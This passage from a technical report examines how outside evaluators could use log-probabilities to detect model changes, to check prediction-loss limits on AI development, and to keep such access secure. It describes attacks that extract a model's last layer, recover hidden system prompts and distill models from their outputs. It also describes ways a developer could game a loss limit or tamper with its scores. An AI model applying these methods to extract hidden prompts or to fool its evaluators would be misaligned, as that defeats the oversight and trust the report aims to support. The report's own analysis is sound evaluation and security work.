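Ristea and Mavroudis point out that no set of prompts can prove a model's identity if the provider has tuned the new model to give the old model's answers to them. Stronger proof requires the provider to cooperate, for example by running the model on secure hardware that signs a record of the weights and software in use. Cai and colleagues tested such hardware with an 8-billion-parameter model and found that it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Contracts can also be an obstacle, as Abraham and Bucknall found that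 six of the nine companies had terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way.

### What a detected change means for safety

A positive result shows that the output distribution has changed, not that the model has become more dangerous. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that quantization can strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a programming test. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), the shift in an individual answer's likelihood predicted fairly well which answers got worse after some updates, but was almost useless after others. A positive result is therefore a reason to repeat the safety test.

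These tests can also miss changes. If a provider removes a filter that blocks dangerous answers, the model's reply to "x" stays the same, so neither log-probability tracking nor B3IT will detect the removal. An evaluator can catch some of these changes by regularly sending a small, fixed set of harmful requests and counting refusals, which requires only the model's text output.

### The price of doing without log-probabilities

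Any change in how a model behaves alters the distribution of its text, so this check is always possible in principle without log-probabilities. Their absence barely raises the cost if the model accepts temperature zero and shows its first token, and if the evaluator can find prompts where the top candidates for that token are nearly tied. Under those conditions, B3IT costs a fraction of a cent per check.

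The newest closed models don't meet those conditions. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 fixes the temperature at the default and always reasons before answering. B3IT already failed on two endpoints that hid their reasoning. An evaluator of these models has to compare whole answers. A check that uses 250 answers, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning each, takes 500,000 tokens. At the $12 per million output tokens assumed for GPT-4.1 in the table, each check would cost $6, and daily checks would cost about $2,200 a year. They would probably still miss changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

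Returning log-probabilities for the visible answer alone would not help much, because they vary with the hidden reasoning that precedes the answer. The cheap check would work again if the provider returned log-probabilities either for the first token the model generates, before any reasoning, or for a short fixed text.

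## Measuring prediction loss for limits on AI development

Scoring a fixed text can show whether a model has changed and how well it predicts the text, which is measured by its prediction loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using prediction loss to set common limits on AI development. Rival companies and governments could rely on such a limit only if they trusted the figures, and only the developers can currently produce them for closed models.

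### Calculating the loss

Prediction loss is measured as log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability per token on text the developer held out of the training data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator looks up the probability the model gives to "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for the other tokens, and averages the negative logarithms. If "really", "like" and "chocolate" had probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.02, the negative logarithms would be 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91, and the log-perplexity would be 2.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Perplexity would be e to the power of 2.61, or 13.6, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13.6 equally likely tokens.

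The formula is the same as for average loss in membership inference. Here, however, the evaluator already knows the model did not train on the text, so a low loss reflects general skill at prediction.

To measure prediction loss, the evaluator needs the base model's log-probabilities for text the model did not write. Training a model as an assistant changes its probabilities, as OpenAI's calibration results for GPT-4 showed, so the finished product's loss would not measure pretraining alone. Public APIs for closed frontier models normally offer neither the base model nor log-probabilities for supplied text.

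### OpenAI's proposal

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki argues that better compressors explain much of the progress in AI, and that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

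The essay includes OpenAI's own figures, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists. The last column converts them into perplexity.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

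These values are much lower than in the chocolate example because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019 and has used held-out internal code for models from GPT-3.5 onwards.

Better methods let a developer train a stronger model with the same amount of computation. A limit on training computation would miss that improvement, but a limit on loss could account for it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit on loss could have applied to these models even though a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not have.

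### How fast the loss is falling

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after their release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a fit of two joined straight lines that excludes an unreleased OpenAI model. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted.

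The difference matters for a limit because a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the faster rate, but in about two years and nine months at the slower one.

The faster rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits OpenAI's loss, which fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 0.90 for o3 in 2025. Anthropic's curve also fits to some extent. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. If gw is right, some of OpenAI's faster improvement in 2026 comes from catching up and will end once it has caught up.

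Measures of what finished models can do show no matching break. Techkoll names two such measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length. Better use of these tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. If their hypothesis is right, a sharp fall in loss need not mean an equally sharp rise in capability, and progress can continue while loss stays flat.

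### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's internal capability index, on which higher is better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports these values from the post:

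| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher. Both answer without long reasoning, so loss is informative about capability when post-training is similar. But o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A minimum allowed loss just below 0.90 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable.

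Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the measured loss by how they organise training or format the test. Under a limit, a developer benefits from a worse score, which reverses the usual incentive to cheat on a benchmark. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, however capable it was. A developer could also make a subtler change, such as altering a base model so that it spreads a tenth of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary at every position. This raises the loss by about 0.105, the negative logarithm of 0.9, so a model at 0.76 would appear to be at about 0.865. The developer can reverse the change exactly after the test.

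The third objection is that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers can keep improving their models by scaling up reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path."

Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain under such a limit, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's log-perplexity on recent text, then fitted a linear formula to predict the finished model's ECI score from that value and the release date. At a fixed log-perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models over the same period (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

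This is an optimistic estimate of the cap's effect, as Ivanov's "at most" implies. The models come from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a cap, they would move researchers and computers to whatever remained unrestricted, which would probably speed up progress there. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not carry over to closed frontier models. Even so, a limit that slowed progress by a third or a half could be useful if monitoring improved in the meantime and developers did not replace pretraining with something riskier.

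Kaplan would rather combine several measures, which according to oaoage would cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allows other measurements alongside prediction loss, so the two disagree mainly about how much weight to give it.

### What an outsider could check

Outsiders cannot compare the loss levels that companies publish, because each company measures loss on its own private code. A loss of 0.80 on one company's code could reflect a better or worse model than 0.80 on another's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

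The slope of a loss curve also depends on the test text. If half the tokens are so predictable that every model gets them right, improvement on the other half lowers the average loss only half as much. The date when a curve bends is therefore easier to compare across tests than its steepness.

A full check is possible with open-weight models. Ivanov downloaded the base models and scored them on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all newer than the models' training data. He found that the type of text made little difference to the result. This partly answers the researcher Toby Ord's criticism that testing on code exaggerates recent progress because newer models train on more code.

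For a closed model that accepted prefill, an evaluator could estimate the loss by inverse binomial sampling, which repeats each position until the right token appears. The variance is at most 1.64 per token, so for a text of 10,000 tokens

standard error of the average ≤ √(1.64 / 10,000) ≈ 0.013 nats

The prediction loss of OpenAI's models fell by that much in a month at METR's faster rate. One pass over the text would therefore be precise enough to place a model on the 2026 trend to within a few months, but not to tell o1 from o3.

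The number of calls is the difficulty. A token with probability p takes 1/p calls on average. If the text resembles the model's own output, a token with probability p also turns up in it with probability p. The average number of calls at each position is then

Σᵥ pᵥ × (1 / pᵥ) = number of tokens in the vocabulary

where the sum runs over every token v that the model can produce. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a text of 10,000 tokens would take 2 billion calls on average. At 1,000 calls a second, that is 23 days. At the $12 per million output tokens assumed earlier for GPT-4.1, the single-token outputs would cost $24,000, and the evaluator would also pay to send the preceding text with every call.

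Extremely rare tokens account for most of this average, so a typical text would take fewer calls and an unlucky one far more. An evaluator could avoid the worst cases by stopping after a fixed number of draws for each token. The average number of calls per position would then equal the average number of different tokens the model produces in that many draws. If 1,000 draws gave 50 different tokens on average, the whole text would take about 500,000 calls. However, stopping early biases the estimate and makes the model look better than it is. If one token in 200 had a true log-probability of about −9.5, stopping after 1,000 draws would lower the estimated loss by about 0.01, nearly as much as the sampling error.

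A determined evaluator could make 500,000 API calls, but they would measure the loss of the released assistant instead of the base model. No correction converts the assistant's loss into the base model's.

The models that matter most to a limit may have no public API. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's curve ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is markedly better than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's curve also ends with an unreleased model. A check made only after release would come after the developer had crossed the limit and perhaps used the model for months.

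### What verification would take

Comparing prediction loss across models would require testing them on the same text, which developers must not have seen. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) offers a precedent, a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of text. Using many domains would make it harder for a developer to keep a model's loss above a limit by neglecting one kind of text in training. But text from a public benchmark can leak into training data and lower the loss by accident. A developer that knew the text could also train its model to predict it badly. A neutral body would therefore have to collect new text for each round and keep it secret until the test.

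The text should be long as well as varied. thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. If the loss varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average over a random sample of 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.02 nats, while 10 million tokens reduce it to 0.0006. The true errors would be larger, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.

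The unit should be nats per byte of text, because a loss per token depends on how a model splits the text. Suppose two models both give a 40,000-byte file a total log-probability of −9,000:

| | Tokens in the file | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| Model B | 12,500 | 0.72 | 0.225 |

The models predict the file equally well, but model B appears far better per token. The same problem can distort the trend for one company's models. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on the test code, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. An uncorrected curve could therefore understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

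Someone with access to the base model then has to score the text, which takes little compute. For a model that uses a trillion parameters per token, scoring 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or two ten-millionths of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The developer could run the test while an outsider watches, or an embedded evaluator could run it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already describes plans for such evaluators to monitor other measures of pace.

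The parties should agree beforehand on what the evaluator may publish. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing loss values gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A limit on loss requires less disclosure than a loss curve, since the evaluator could report only whether each model's loss stayed above the agreed value.

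The evaluator also needs proof of which model produced the score. Before receiving the text, the developer could publish a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could later run the same weights on the same text and check the score. To confirm that an assistant sold as a product was built from that base model, the auditor would need training records showing which weights it started from.

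A hash does not reveal models that the developer leaves out, so the auditor would also need a list of all large training runs, perhaps checked against records of computer use. A developer could also score an early version of the base model, then keep training it and call the extra training post-training. The rule could prevent this by applying to the lowest loss of any saved version, including those from later stages. To counter deliberate handicaps such as the missing letter Z, the evaluator could briefly train a copy of the model on similar text before scoring it. The missing ability would probably return quickly, and a large drop in loss would suggest that the original model's score was misleading.

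## Why developers withhold log-probabilities and how to supply them more safely

Log-probabilities can help outsiders work out how a developer built its model, recover instructions that the developer hides from users, and train a copy of the model. These risks depend on which numbers the developer returns, how many, and to whom. A developer can often give safety evaluators what they need while withholding most of what a competitor would want.

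### What probabilities reveal about a model's design

At its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The length of the list is the model's width. LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its 32,000 logits can't vary independently, because they are all computed from the same 4,096 numbers and one fixed table of weights, the last layer. Someone who collects enough complete sets of log-probabilities can therefore work out the width by calculating how many independent numbers produced them. The same data reveal the last layer, apart from an unknown transformation.

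Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They recovered the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800, and OpenAI confirmed both widths. The team estimated that extracting the full last layers of those two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently spent under $1,000 to find that GPT-3.5 Turbo's width was at most about 4,650. They guessed that it was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two.

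The direct harm from revealing a model's width and last layer seems small. The width hints at the model's size, but Finlayson and colleagues say that knowing it wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. The last layer of LLaMA 7B holds only about 2% of its weights, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to deeper layers.

OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. Neither company had been returning full distributions, but the researchers had reconstructed them with token biases, which can lift any token into the top-k list. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack was about ten times cheaper when an API offered both biases and log-probabilities, but it also worked with biases alone. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that recovers full distributions once a provider removes biases. Removing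 biases therefore protects the model's design better than removing log-probabilities.

The leak also depends on the kind of access:

- With the full distribution, slightly more responses than the model's width are enough to reveal that width.
- With top-k output and no biases, this method fails as long as k is smaller than the width. Each new prompt produces thousands of new internal numbers, and 20 values are too few to pin them down.
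- With scoring, an attacker would have to piece the distributions together one value at a time. For a width of 4,096, that means almost 17 million values, for more than 4,096 different next tokens after each of more than 4,096 openings.

OpenAI's API used to offer a form of scoring by returning log-probabilities for the prompt as well as the answer, but the company removed that combination in 2023.

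Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak also has benefits, because the set of outputs a model can produce works as its signature. If log-probabilities change but still fit the old signature, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes, the provider has altered the last layer. Customers can't check for these changes this way if the API withholds log-probabilities.

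### Recovering hidden prompts

Many products hide their system prompt from users. The prompt affects every later probability, so the probabilities carry information about it. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a method that reconstructs prompts from next-token probabilities. On Llama-2 7B, the method recovered 27% of prompts exactly.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts using the probabilities at up to 64 generated tokens. The table compares how many prompts they recovered word for word from Llama 2 Chat with how many a text-only method recovered.

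| Hidden prompts | Recovered from text | Recovered from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in the training data | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Coding requests | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Requests from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 1.2% | 13.0% |

System prompts were much harder to reconstruct. The reconstructions scored 38 out of 100 for shared tokens on one collection, compared with 25 for the text-only method, and 34 compared with 32 on another. Llama 3 Instruct was also harder to attack than Llama 2 Chat. Nazir and colleagues trained their method on outputs from two million prompts to the target model. When they applied it to a Mistral model without retraining, the text-only method did better. The probability method also needs as many log-probabilities at each generated token as the model's width, far more than a top-k list contains.

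Hiding probabilities doesn't fully protect a prompt either. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes an attack that recovers prompts from generated text alone, although it assumes the attacker has the model's weights.

This risk hardly applies to safety evaluators, who write their own prompts. The developer can run the evaluators' tests without a system prompt or show them the one it uses. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt even in their minimal level of disclosure.

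### Copying a model from its outputs

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Log-probabilities make distillation more efficient because they contain more information than a sampled token. In the Greek sun example, one sampled answer shows only that the model wrote B, while the log-probabilities show how likely each of the three letters was. Estimating the probability of C with a relative error of 10% would take about 2,300 sampled answers.

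But distillation also works from text. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. For example, they allege that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Anthropic's API doesn't return log-probabilities, so any copying of Claude probably relied on text alone. If the accusations are right, withholding log-probabilities did not prevent the copying, though the number of tokens doesn't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

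Withholding log-probabilities can even give evaluators more material for training a copy of the model. Suppose an evaluator tests 313 harmful requests by sampling 10,000 answers of 200 tokens to each. The evaluator then has 626 million tokens of the model's own writing. If the evaluator could instead get scores for answers written by a proposal model as good as the one in the earlier example, about 55 answers per request would be enough. The evaluator would then receive 3.4 million log-probabilities, all for text written by a different model.

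Heavy sampling also makes evaluators look like people attempting distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its outputs. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. If a company did this to an evaluator by mistake, the evaluator's estimates would be wrong with no sign of a problem.

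### Vetted evaluators and the public

A public API has to be secure against anonymous users, including competitors and foreign governments. If the developer gives access only to a few evaluators under contract, it knows who they are, can log their requests and can end their access.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to rate the security risks of giving evaluators different kinds of access. Google supported the project. Querying a model, which in their ratings includes seeing its logits, was among the lowest-risk kinds of access overall. They rated its risk as medium for model theft and high only for finding ways around safety training, which an evaluator can do with text alone. The ratings are only indicative. They also group logits with ordinary answers and raw reasoning, so they don't isolate the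 risk that log-probabilities add.

Some risk remains because an attacker could steal an evaluator's password, or staff who test several companies' models could carry knowledge from one company to another. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, access limited to the agreed task, and a contractual ban on storing data in a way that would support distillation. Such a ban should still let evaluators keep reference log-probabilities, which they need to check later whether the model has changed.

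### Comparing ways to supply the numbers

| Method | Evaluations that survive | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or noise on each token | Calibration at middling confidence; detection of large model changes | Distorts importance weights on long texts |
| Query limits | All, if the limit counts the right thing | Developer must track requests |
| Scoring only | Importance sampling, membership inference, forecasting, prediction loss, change detection and most calibration | Evaluator doesn't see unexpected alternatives |
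| Final statistic only | Prediction loss, pooled membership inference, calibration scores and some rare-behaviour estimates | Evaluator can't inspect outliers |
| Secure enclave | Any that both sides agree to run | Hard to operate at scale |
| On-site work | All, including those that need the model's internals | Takes the most staff time |

None of these methods provides the base model or removes the problems of hidden reasoning. The developer has to deal with those separately.

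### Rounding and noise

Carlini and colleagues suggest adding noise to logits as a defence, but warn that it makes the outputs less useful. A small error in one token's log-probability rarely matters, but the errors add up over a long text. Importance sampling turns the total back into a probability, so an error of E in the total multiplies the importance weight by e^E.

Take a 200-token harmful answer that an evaluator wants to score:

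| What the developer does | Error in the total | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds each value to one decimal place, with random errors | Typically 0.41 either way | Typically wrong by a factor of 1.5; 9% too high on average |
| Does the same, but 150 tokens have a probability of 0.97 | 4.6 too high | About 96 times too high |
| Adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value | Typically 1.4 either way | Typically wrong by a factor of 4; 2.7 times too high on average |
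| Rounds each value to three decimal places | At most 0.1 | Wrong by at most 11% |
| Rounds only the total, to one decimal place | At most 0.05 | Wrong by at most 5% |

The second row is the most realistic for coarse rounding, because a model usually finds many tokens in a fluent text almost certain. A probability of 0.97 has a log-probability of −0.03, which rounds to zero. All 150 errors therefore point the same way, and the evaluator would report a rate of harmful answers nearly 100 times too high. (The calculation assumes that the errors on the other 50 tokens cancel.)

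An evaluator who knows the size of the random noise can correct for its average effect by dividing by 2.7. Even then, matching the original precision would take about seven times as many samples. The developer also has to use the same noise whenever someone repeats a request, or anyone could remove the noise by averaging the results.

Coarse rounding also damages other measurements. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 both become 1, so an evaluator can't check calibration at high confidence. If 70% of the tokens in a test file had a probability of 0.97, rounding them to 1 would lower the measured prediction loss by about 0.02 nats. That is more than OpenAI's models improved in a month at METR's faster rate. Random noise avoids this error because it averages out over thousands of tokens.

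Rounding only the total log-probability gives the evaluator the most accurate result while revealing the least detail. An attacker could estimate a single token's log-probability by subtracting one total from another, but only to within 0.1. It isn't clear that this rounding would hide the model's width. Carlini and colleagues ran LLaMA 7B with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, which changes its outputs slightly, and their method for finding the width worked just as well.

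### Query limits and scoring only

A limit on the total number of scored tokens would block a 10-million-token test of prediction loss, even though that test reveals almost nothing about the model's design. A better approach would be to limit how many different next tokens an evaluator can score after the same preceding text. A limit of 1,000 is well below LLaMA 7B's width but would still let an evaluator score hundreds of answers to one prompt.

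Carlini and colleagues describe why such limits are difficult to apply on a public API. An attacker can open many accounts, so the developer has to store every user's requests and pool them, and pooling creates privacy risks. The limit also can't depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. Pooling is much easier with a handful of known evaluators.

With scoring-only access, the developer returns log-probabilities for text the evaluator submits, but returns no top-k lists and accepts no token biases. An evaluator can still measure confidence on a multiple-choice question by scoring each option, and can detect model changes by scoring the same short texts each week. Scoring-only access combined with a limit on alternatives would support most evaluations that need log-probabilities and make the known attack on the last layer impractical.

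### Calculating the result on the developer's servers

The developer can reveal still less by returning only a final result. For an importance-sampling estimate, the evaluator would send the proposal model's answers, their probabilities under that model and the judge's verdicts. The developer's server would compute each answer's probability under the developer's own model and return the estimated rate with its margin of error.

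This hides the individual log-probabilities only if the developer also blocks simple ways of recovering them. An evaluator could submit a single text and get its score, or submit 1,000 texts, then 999 of them, and work out the missing text's score from the difference. Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough noise to each result to hide the effect of any single text. This works well for the average loss over thousands of texts, provided no single text can affect the average much, but badly for importance sampling, where one answer can dominate the estimate. In the earlier example, one wrongly flagged refusal added 22 times the true rate to the estimate, and noise large enough to hide that refusal's effect would also hide the true rate.

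Evaluators also need to find such mistakes, which they can't do from the final estimate alone. The server could list the ten answers with the largest weights, without revealing the weights, so that evaluators could reread those answers.

### Secure enclaves and on-site work

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The developer can load the model into it and the evaluator can load the test, so neither sees the other's material. This matters for a test of prediction loss because the test relies on text the developer hasn't seen, and server-side calculation outside an enclave would reveal that text to the developer.

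Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations. Cai and colleagues measured the low overhead on a small model.

When evaluators work on site, the developer can show them everything without sending it outside the company. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called this the "preferred but currently unfeasible format". METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that close access has become more feasible. However, Anthropic's redactions show that the developer can still control what the public learns.

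### Costs and verification

Scoring takes little compute. In the example with 313 requests, it would process about 180 times fewer answer tokens than drawing 10,000 answers to each request. Staff time is the larger burden. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack staff experienced with the necessary safeguards, and that those they have may be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and following common standards, so that developers and evaluators spend less time negotiating.

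When the developer computes the estimate, the evaluator also has to verify it. The server might run a different model or contain a mistake, and a developer with a release at stake has a reason to prefer a low estimate. The evaluator can test the server by planting prompts with known results. For example, the evaluator can measure from text samples that a prompt produces a harmful answer about 1% of the time, then mix that prompt into a batch and check whether the server's estimate agrees.

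Planted prompts can't reveal an error that affects only behaviour too rare to sample, and this is the behaviour for which the evaluator relies most on the server. An enclave can instead provide a signed record of the program and weights it used. The evaluator can inspect the program beforehand, but still needs evidence that the product runs the same weights.

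## Writing an access requirement for outside evaluators

Some of the evaluations described so far work almost as well with text alone as with log-probabilities, but others hardly work without log-probabilities. An access requirement should name the permissions that this second group needs. The last column of the table uses the earlier distinction between measurements that are impossible, impractical or only noisier without log-probabilities.

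| Evaluation | Least permission for using log-probabilities | Best substitute | Cost or error of the substitute | Without log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of short answers given without reasoning | Top-k log-probabilities of generated text | Agreement among samples | 10 to 50 answers per question; about 500 to tell 0.99 from 0.999 | Noisier; impractical near certainty |
| Finding a reasoning model's likely errors | They add little | Agreement combined with stated confidence | Two runs per question; AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84 | Little lost |
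| Rate of misbehaviour on one prompt | Scoring, with prefill if the evaluator can't alter the model | Counting answers | For a 10% relative error, 9,900 answers at a rate of 0.01 and a million at 0.0001 | Noisier, then impractical |
| Worst response among many prompts | Scoring, or prefill with top-k | Counting answers to each prompt | 100 to 500 answers per prompt; fails if nearly all rates are far below 0.01 | Noisier, then impractical |
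| Membership of one text | Scoring | Sampling each word repeatedly | Nearly 1,000 requests per text; finds 42% of members at 5% false alarms | Noisier, and weak evidence either way |
| Leak of a benchmark with a planted marker | Scoring | Asking the model to complete the marker | A few requests; a failure proves little | Noisier |
| Change in a model that answers directly | Top-k log-probabilities of one token | Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie, at temperature zero | 15 requests per check; $0.25 per 1,000 checks | Slightly noisier |
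| Change in a model that always reasons | Scoring of a short text, or log-probabilities of the first token generated | Comparing whole answers | About $6 per check; misses small updates | Noisier |
| Prediction loss of a base model | Scoring on the base model | Prefill on the base model; none on the released assistant | About 500,000 calls for 10,000 tokens | Impractical on the base model; impossible on the assistant |

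Scoring helps at least partly with every evaluation in the table that benefits from log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of generated text, the form that OpenAI and Google have offered, are enough for only two of these evaluations, calibration of short answers and change detection on models that answer directly. A rule that grants "log-probabilities" without saying which text they cover could therefore fail to help the others.

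### Where existing proposals put log-probabilities

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers to learn what access each kind of work needs. Basic sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, because they mostly tested how models behave. Bucknall and Trager still recommend that developers build a "research API" that would give trusted researchers output logits, a choice of sampling algorithms, stable model versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models.

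Their finding about sampling no longer fully holds. They wanted the research API to add to the features commercial APIs already offered for extensive sampling, but some of those features are now gone. For example, an evaluator with an ordinary account can't set the temperature on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and so has less control over sampling than a researcher had in 2023.

Bucknall and Trager also use "scoring" in a narrower sense, in which the researcher names a token or set of tokens and sees its logit or probability at each position of the output. That would let an evaluator measure how often a model writes one forbidden word, but not find the probability it assigns to a harmful answer that another model wrote.

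Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. At the first level, evaluators can query the model and saved versions from its training, read its raw reasoning, switch off safety filters, and test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The second level adds log-probabilities, unrestricted fine-tuning, a choice of sampling algorithm, and the responses of safety classifiers. The third adds activations, gradients, and full logits.

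They consider the second level "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and they let companies mix permissions from different levels. But grouping log-probabilities with fine-tuning still matters, because a company is likely to announce a level rather than list its permissions. Fine-tuning can teach an evaluator how to remove a model's safeguards, which is more sensitive information than the log-probability of a paragraph. A company that refuses fine-tuning for that reason would describe its access as level one, and evaluators would also lose log-probabilities, which carry less risk. The levels also cover only the log-probabilities "of output tokens", and none of them mentions prefill.

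Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Their summary of the levels includes access to logits at the lowest level, an audit lasting a few weeks to a few months that they loosely estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000. In their discussion of access, however, they set the minimum at sampling through an API with permissive rate limits and say that greater assurance will probably require output logits. A developer and an auditor could therefore cite the paper for opposite positions on whether the lowest level requires logits.

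One reason to include logits in the lowest access level is that scoring would add very little computation to an audit of that size. Another is that auditors at the second level would develop "statistical model signatures" to confirm that the deployed model is the one they audited. Using log-probabilities takes the fewest resources, but an auditor who first gets them at that level has no reference values from earlier audits.

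### What the EU Code of Practice requires

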